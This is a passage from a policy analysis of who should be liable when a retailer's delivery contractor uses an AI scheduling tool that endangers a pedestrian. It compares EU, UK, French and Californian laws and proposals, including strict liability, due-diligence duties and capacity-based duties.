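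In the delivery case, the delivery firm chose the scheduling tool and the retailer never asked about it. Some proposals could still apply to the retailer, depending on how courts and regulators interpret them. The proposals differ in what they would require the retailer to do beforehand and pay afterwards.

### The European Parliament's frontend and backend operators

The European Parliament's 2020 resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* asked the European Commission to propose a new law and attached a full draft. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The draft makes "operators" liable and defines the term to cover more than the party that runs the tool.

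A frontend operator is anyone who has a degree of control over a risk connected with the AI system's operation and benefits from that operation. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. The vendor of the scheduling tool would be a backend operator if it hosts and updates the software, unless product liability law already covers the vendor.

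The delivery firm is clearly a frontend operator. The retailer probably passes the benefit test, because tight schedules bring it faster or cheaper deliveries, although it could argue that it benefits from the vans and not the software. Control is harder to establish. The draft defines it as any action that influences how the system operates, and so the extent of the risk to outsiders, including determining the system's input. A retailer whose half-hour delivery windows go into the tool determines some of its input, while one that asks only for delivery by Friday has much less influence.

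Even the retailer with the half-hour windows could argue that it is not an operator, because it decided nothing about the AI. The draft compares an operator to the owner of a car and describes the frontend operator as the person who "primarily" decides on the use of the AI system. A court would have to choose between the draft's broad definition and this narrower description.

An operator's liability would depend on the type of system. For high-risk systems on an official list, operators would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They would owe at most €2 million in total for deaths and injuries from a single operation of the system. Parliament meant the list for autonomous systems that endanger people at random, so it would probably not include a tool that plans routes for human drivers. For all other systems, courts would presume that the operator was at fault unless the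 operator proved otherwise.

An operator could rebut the presumption by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all the updates. The draft makes allowances for operators that know little about algorithms. For example, it would presume that an operator had chosen carefully if the operator picked a certified system. An operator could also avoid liability by proving that somebody activated the system without its knowledge and that it had taken all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent this.

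A retailer that never asked about the tool could use neither defence, because it did not choose or monitor the system and took no measures to stop anyone from activating it. Its ignorance would count against it if it met the definition of an operator, but by staying uninvolved with the tool, it might never meet that definition.

Suppose the pedestrian's injuries come to €1.5 million, and a court attributes 30% of the control to the retailer and 70% to the delivery firm, which can pay only €200,000. Operators are jointly and severally liable under the draft, so she can collect the full €1.5 million from the retailer. The retailer can then claim €1.05 million from the delivery firm but will recover only €200,000, so it bears €1.3 million, or 87% of the loss, despite having only 30% of the control. This is hard on the retailer, but the alternative would leave most of the loss with the pedestrian,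 who had no control.

In 2022 the Commission instead proposed the narrower AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The pedestrian would still have needed to show that the retailer was at fault under national law, so the directive would have helped her more against the delivery firm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records.

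### The Product Liability Directive and California's AB 316

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces its earlier rules on defective products and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, and it expressly treats software as a product. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that when courts decide whether a product is defective, they consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after its release.

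If the scheduling tool ignores speed limits when it estimates driving times, the pedestrian could sue the vendor without proving that anyone there was careless. The vendor would probably reply that the driver chose to speed, or that the delivery firm picked the settings. The retailer did not make the tool, so the pedestrian would have no claim against it under the directive.

However, the directive treats the retailer as a manufacturer if it has a scheduling tool designed for it or sells one under its own brand. A firm can therefore be liable for software it commissions, but not for a service it commissions from a supplier that uses software. The AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer make much the same distinction.

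The directive also leaves out some harms that AI causes. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, so the applicant whom a ranking tool rejected because of her age could not use it.

According to Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, California's AB 316 means that a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer rely on the system's autonomous operation as a defence in itself. The delivery firm could not defend itself in a Californian court by arguing that the tool had made its own decision. The retailer, however, has a different defence, which is that a separate business did the work. AB 316 does not affect that defence and, as Yao points out, does not settle how the parties should share responsibility.

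Both laws help the pedestrian if the vendor or the delivery firm can pay. They also increase the advantage of outsourcing, because a retailer that built and ran the tool itself could be liable under both.

### The TUC's bill on AI at work

The *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) is a model law from the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions. The barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters drafted it. It has not become law.

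Clause 26 would make an employer legally responsible for every decision of an AI system that it deploys. If an agent deploys the system on a principal's behalf and with its authority, the law would treat the decision as the act of both. The bill uses "principal" in the narrower sense of agency law, but its notes give an example close to outsourced hiring. In it, a healthcare provider asks a recruitment agent to find fifty nurses. The agent's tool shows the advertisements only to women because it calculates that men are unlikely to be interested. A man who never saw the advertisements could sue the provider or the agent.

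The retailer that hired a recruiter to fill its warehouse jobs would be in the provider's position. It should not be able to avoid liability by arguing that it authorised a search for staff and not the use of AI. The Equality Act 2010, which the bill would amend, already makes principals liable for what their agents do with their authority, whether or not the principals knew or approved.

Clause 29 deals with proof. Once an applicant alleged discrimination through reliance on an AI system, the employer or agent would lose unless it proved that neither it nor the system had discriminated. It would have a defence if it met all of these conditions:

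- It did not create or modify the system.
- It audited the system for discrimination at each stage of the value chain before using it for high-risk decisions.
- It had safeguards against discrimination after the audit, and monitored the steps meant to stop its staff from using the system in a discriminatory way.

A retailer that did not know about the ranking tool could not have audited it. It might try to rely on an audit by the recruiter, but the clause requires the defendant to have done the auditing, so the retailer would be wise to settle the question of auditing before signing the contract.

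This defence can make it harder for victims to get redress. In another of the bill's examples, an employer buys a system that puts together project teams, audits it and reviews its effects every year. A woman complains that the system keeps assigning her to inferior projects because of her sex, and the employer cannot explain why. The employer's defence would succeed. The bill leaves open claims against other companies in the value chain under different parts of the Equality Act, but she would have to work out which to sue and may have had no dealings with any of them. Employees who relied on the system would not be personally liable either.

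The bill would do much less in the delivery case. It presumes that decisions about working hours are high-risk, so the delivery firm would have to assess the scheduling tool's risks, consult its drivers and explain decisions to them on request. The retailer does not employ the drivers, and the delivery firm does not act as the retailer's agent when it schedules them. The pedestrian is neither a worker nor a jobseeker, so she would gain nothing directly.

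### Due-diligence duties for very large companies

A due-diligence duty requires a company to look for and reduce risks among its suppliers and contractors, and the company breaches it by checking poorly. France adopted an influential version in its 2017 vigilance law, which applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. These companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment, including harm caused by subcontractors with which they have an established commercial relationship. Victims can claim damages if they prove that a proper plan would have prevented the harm.

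The first French judgment on the content of a plan came in December 2023, when a Paris court ordered La Poste, the French postal and delivery group, to improve its plan after a union complained about undocumented workers at its subcontractors. La Poste had to map its risks more precisely and use the map to assess subcontractors, but the court declined to impose the particular safeguards the union wanted. An appeal court upheld the order in 2025.

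The French law does not mention AI, but it can still apply to dangers that AI creates. A retailer covered by the law would have to consider whether its delivery subcontractors endanger people, and an impossible schedule is dangerous whether software or a human dispatcher draws it up.

The EU followed in 2024 with the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, then cut it back before any company had to comply. The original version would eventually have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. According to the European Commission, the 2026 amendments raised those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. National governments must apply the rules from July 2029.

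The directive would cover a retailer with a €10 billion turnover and 5,000 employees but not a shoe chain with 800 employees, although the vans delivering the chain's parcels can do just as much damage.

A covered company has to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in its own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". That chain includes business partners that transport the company's products on its behalf, so the delivery firm should be part of it. The drivers' working conditions fit the directive's list of human rights more easily than a passer-by's road accident does, but the same schedules endanger both drivers and passers-by.

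It is less certain whether the retailer would discover the tool. The European Parliament's summary of the amendments, *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, describes a two-stage process. The company first looks for the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe, using only reasonably available information, and then investigates those areas in depth.

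The retailer already knows its delivery windows, the fines it charges and any customer complaints about speeding vans. That may be enough for it to mark deliveries as a serious risk. But it could also conclude that the factories making its shoes are more dangerous, investigate those instead and never learn about the scheduling tool. Putting the factories first might even be right. If the retailer did investigate deliveries, it could request only limited information from a small contractor.

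The amendments also weakened the victim's position. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, the 2024 text strengthened victims' right to a remedy through a common European rule on civil liability. Liability now depends on national law. Where that law holds a company liable for damage caused by poor due diligence, victims are entitled to full compensation. Elsewhere, the pedestrian could receive nothing even if the retailer were fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €300 million.

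BIICL's *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* warns that the two laws may impose overlapping and possibly conflicting duties on large companies that provide AI systems. The retailer, by contrast, provides no AI and probably does not count as using any under the Commission's deployer test, so only the due-diligence directive might require it to ask about its contractor's schedules.

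### Regulating the suppliers of AI

Regulation could instead cover the companies that supply the AI. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examine this option for online platforms, data protection and British financial services. They would keep the company that uses the AI primarily responsible. But they argue that this company often cannot understand or control risks that arose earlier in the supply chain, because suppliers keep information confidential, are themselves unaware of the risks, or supply components that become dangerous only in combination. Microsoft funded the research, although its conclusions would subject suppliers like Microsoft to more regulation.

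Regulators can impose duties on suppliers through the suppliers' contracts with regulated customers. When a British financial firm outsources IT, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires it to ensure that the provider discloses developments that could seriously affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that these rules encouraged outsourcing providers to offer special terms to financial firms, but expect more resistance from suppliers of AI agents, because the agents' behaviour is hard to predict and so hard to make promises about.

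These rules work because the bank is both the customer and the regulated company, like a Medicare Advantage insurer. A similar rule for parcel deliveries would require the retailer to obtain the same rights from its delivery firm, so that an inspector could read the schedules. No such regulator supervises how shoe shops buy deliveries, so somebody would have to create one or give the job to an existing safety regulator.

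British law also allows direct regulation of a few suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then submit annual self-assessments, test how it would handle different scenarios and practise managing incidents. Reed and colleagues expected the government to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026. The vendor of a van-scheduling tool would not qualify, because its failure would delay parcels but not threaten the financial system.

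Direct regulation has other limits. A regulator may lack the expertise to understand the information it receives, and foreign governments may object to rules for their companies. If many countries regulate the same supplier, their demands may also conflict. Reed and colleagues think such conflicts are manageable in finance, where regulators already coordinate internationally, but a serious problem for online content.

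The main weakness for the pedestrian is that regulating the vendor leaves the retailer's terms unchanged. Even an excellent tool will produce a dangerous schedule if its user tells it to fit ten hours of deliveries into eight. A regulated tool might reject that instruction or warn the dispatcher, which would be a real improvement, but the retailer could keep fining the delivery firm for lateness.

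### Placing duties where the capacity lies

Brown (2023) proposes a more flexible approach in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. He argues that regulators should give companies different duties and take account of their unequal resources. A small business that deals directly with customers may not have the power, access or capability to address every risk. Regulators should therefore require companies to share critical information along the chain, and a company that notices a problem should have a way to report it to the supplier best placed to fix it.

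*Delegation Rights* (2026) would likewise place responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes passed risk management on to their users, which works badly when the users have little practical control.

In the delivery case, the vendor can correct how the tool estimates driving times. The delivery firm can change the settings and tell drivers to ignore an impossible schedule. The retailer can widen the delivery windows, stop the fines or pay more per parcel. A duty based on capacity would make each of them responsible for what it can change, and the retailer would not have to understand the software to meet its duty. Brown was concerned with companies that develop, supply and use AI, so including a customer like the retailer extends his argument, but the same reasons apply.

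The approach is harder to turn into a rule. After the accident, each company could plausibly claim that another was better placed to prevent it. If the retailer's duty depended on the expertise it actually had, the retailer could also shrink that duty by dismissing the two people who understood logistics. The duty would instead have to depend on what a company of its size could reasonably be expected to know and do.

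The table compares how the proposals and laws would apply to the delivery case.

| Proposal or law | Who owes a duty | What the retailer must do or answer for | Who pays the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's 2020 draft | The delivery firm, perhaps the vendor, and the retailer if its delivery windows count as control | The whole loss, if it is an operator | Any operator that can pay |
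| TUC bill | The delivery firm, to its drivers | Nothing here, but discrimination by a recruiter acting as its agent | Nobody under the bill |
| EU due-diligence directive | The retailer, if it is large enough | Finding and reducing serious risks | The retailer, if national law makes it liable |
| Regulation through suppliers | Regulated users and some suppliers | Nothing, unless a regulator covers its deliveries | Nobody under these rules |
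| Brown's approach, extended to customers | Each company, for what it can change | Its delivery windows, fines and prices | Depends on the law that adopts it |
| Product Liability Directive | The vendor | Nothing, unless it had the tool made or branded it | The vendor, if the tool was defective |
| AB 316 | Nobody new | Nothing new | The delivery firm or vendor, if otherwise liable |

### Expertise, small contractors and paperwork

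Businesses can fairly object that a shoe company does not know how to assess scheduling software, and may have hired a delivery firm for that reason. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that if preventing a harm was impracticable, holding the human behind the AI liable deters nothing and may seem unfair.

The objection is strong against a duty to test the software, but much less so when the duty concerns the retailer's own terms, such as its delivery times. A principal that needs technical assurance, for example about a tool that ranks job applicants, can ask for an independent audit or insist on a certified product. Parliament's draft would have rewarded an operator for choosing a certified product.

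If the retailer set generous delivery windows and chose a reputable firm, making the retailer pay would probably not prevent many accidents. The remaining argument for making it pay is that the pedestrian needs compensation and the retailer can afford it. Compulsory insurance for the delivery firm could compensate the pedestrian without involving the retailer, as long as the policy was large enough.

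Another reason small contractors may lose work is that paperwork takes them more time per van. Suppose every client sends its delivery firm a questionnaire about AI that takes 20 hours to complete. A firm with ten vans and five clients spends 100 hours a year on the forms, or ten hours per van. A firm with 500 vans and 50 clients spends 1,000 hours, or two hours per van. The larger firm can add less to its prices to cover the work, and a cautious client may also prefer it because it has a compliance department.

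A standard form that each contractor completed once would reduce the small firm's work to 20 hours, or two hours per van. The European Commission is preparing guidance and model contract clauses for the due-diligence directive, and these may have a similar effect. The TUC bill would let ministers exempt employers with fewer than ten employees from most of its transparency duties, but not from liability for discrimination.

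Exempting small contractors or limiting the questions they can be asked also has a drawback, because they are often the ones that cannot pay for an accident. If the retailer may not question them, it loses information about the firms for which pedestrians most need somebody to have it. It would be better to get the technical information from the vendor, which could prepare it once for all its customers. The delivery firm would then only have to report how it uses the tool.

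Checks can also become a matter of completing paperwork. Reed and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act's detailed procedures because a regulator can confirm that a company ran its tests and completed its documents without judging whether the AI became any safer. Brown gives an example from the gold supply chain. Technology companies had codes of conduct for suppliers, and audit schemes existed, yet in 2021 Brazilian police found that since 2015 companies had been illegally extracting gold from the land of the Kayapó, an Indigenous people. Some of that gold may have ended up in phones and game consoles.

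One reply is to regulate results and let the company choose its procedures. A retailer could receive monthly figures on how often its delivery firm's vans exceeded the speed limit, which would be harder to fake than a policy document. Strict monitoring of American clothing contractors also seems to have worked better than written promises.

But rules about results can weaken in practice. Reed and colleagues explain that regulators publish guidance on how to comply and then go easier on companies that followed it, so an apparently absolute duty to achieve a result becomes closer to a duty of due diligence. The retailer might then only have to prove that it had collected the speed figures, even if it had done nothing about them.

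### Rules that reward ignorance

A duty that depends on what a company knows or controls can give the company a reason to know and control less, as the retained-control rule and the deployer test do. Reed and colleagues point out that a company that monitors its AI thoroughly may also create evidence that several regulators could use against it. If a bank's checks for the FCA reveal bias in its credit scoring, the same finding could show that it has breached the AI Act and data protection law.

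Courts can respond by asking what a company ought to have known. Blycha and colleagues argue that employees' unauthorized use of AI agents is now so widespread that directors ought to know of the risk, even if they do not know of the use. A retailer in 2026 should likewise expect a delivery firm to plan its routes with AI. However, what the retailer should have known matters only if it owed the pedestrian a duty, and it usually did not. Legislation could deal with this in several ways.

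**Strict liability** removes the benefit of ignorance only if it applies to the company that commissions the work. Parliament's draft applied it to operators, so the retailer could still have avoided it by staying away from the tool. If the retailer were liable for every accident during the deliveries it ordered, it would have a good reason to ask about safety, since a safer contractor would reduce its costs.

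The drawback is that the retailer would sometimes pay for accidents it could not have prevented. A large retailer could insure against them, but a florist that sends out ten bouquets a week might struggle to find affordable cover. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent could discourage companies from using agents if the companies have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. Strict liability for principals could similarly discourage them from hiring small contractors. Limiting that liability to what the contractor and its insurer cannot pay, along the lines of Florida's oil-spill law, would make it cheaper for principals.

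**A duty to ask** would require the retailer to find out, before signing or renewing a contract, whether software plans the routes, whether drivers can refuse a schedule, and how often the vans speed. Failing to ask would itself be a breach, so a regulator could enforce the duty before anybody was hurt. For most companies, complying would take a few hours per contract.

A duty to ask would do less for the pedestrian. The delivery firm might give a false answer, or might not understand its own tool. If the retailer never asked, she would need a legal right to damages and would probably have to prove that the right question would have prevented the accident. The retailer would also be tempted to ask vaguely, in case a detailed answer exposed it to more liability. The law could reduce that temptation by stating that asking does not by itself amount to control, but that ignoring a worrying answer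 is a breach. The EU's due-diligence directive is a weak version of this duty, because a company starts with the information reasonably available to it, and one that has asked few questions may have little.

Under **a presumption of control**, the law would presume that the retailer controlled how the delivery firm worked unless the retailer showed otherwise. This is fair in one respect, because the retailer, not the pedestrian, has the contract, the emails and the record of fines. The EU's Platform Work Directive already uses a similar presumption.

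But a retailer that had deliberately kept its distance from the delivery firm could easily rebut the presumption by producing a short contract and an empty correspondence file. The presumption would solve the pedestrian's problem with evidence, but retailers would still benefit from ignorance. To remove that benefit, the law would have to accept a rebuttal only from a retailer that had asked how the delivery firm planned its routes and had given it enough time and money to do the work safely. That would protect careful retailers, but some would settle weak claims to avoid the expense of proving their care.
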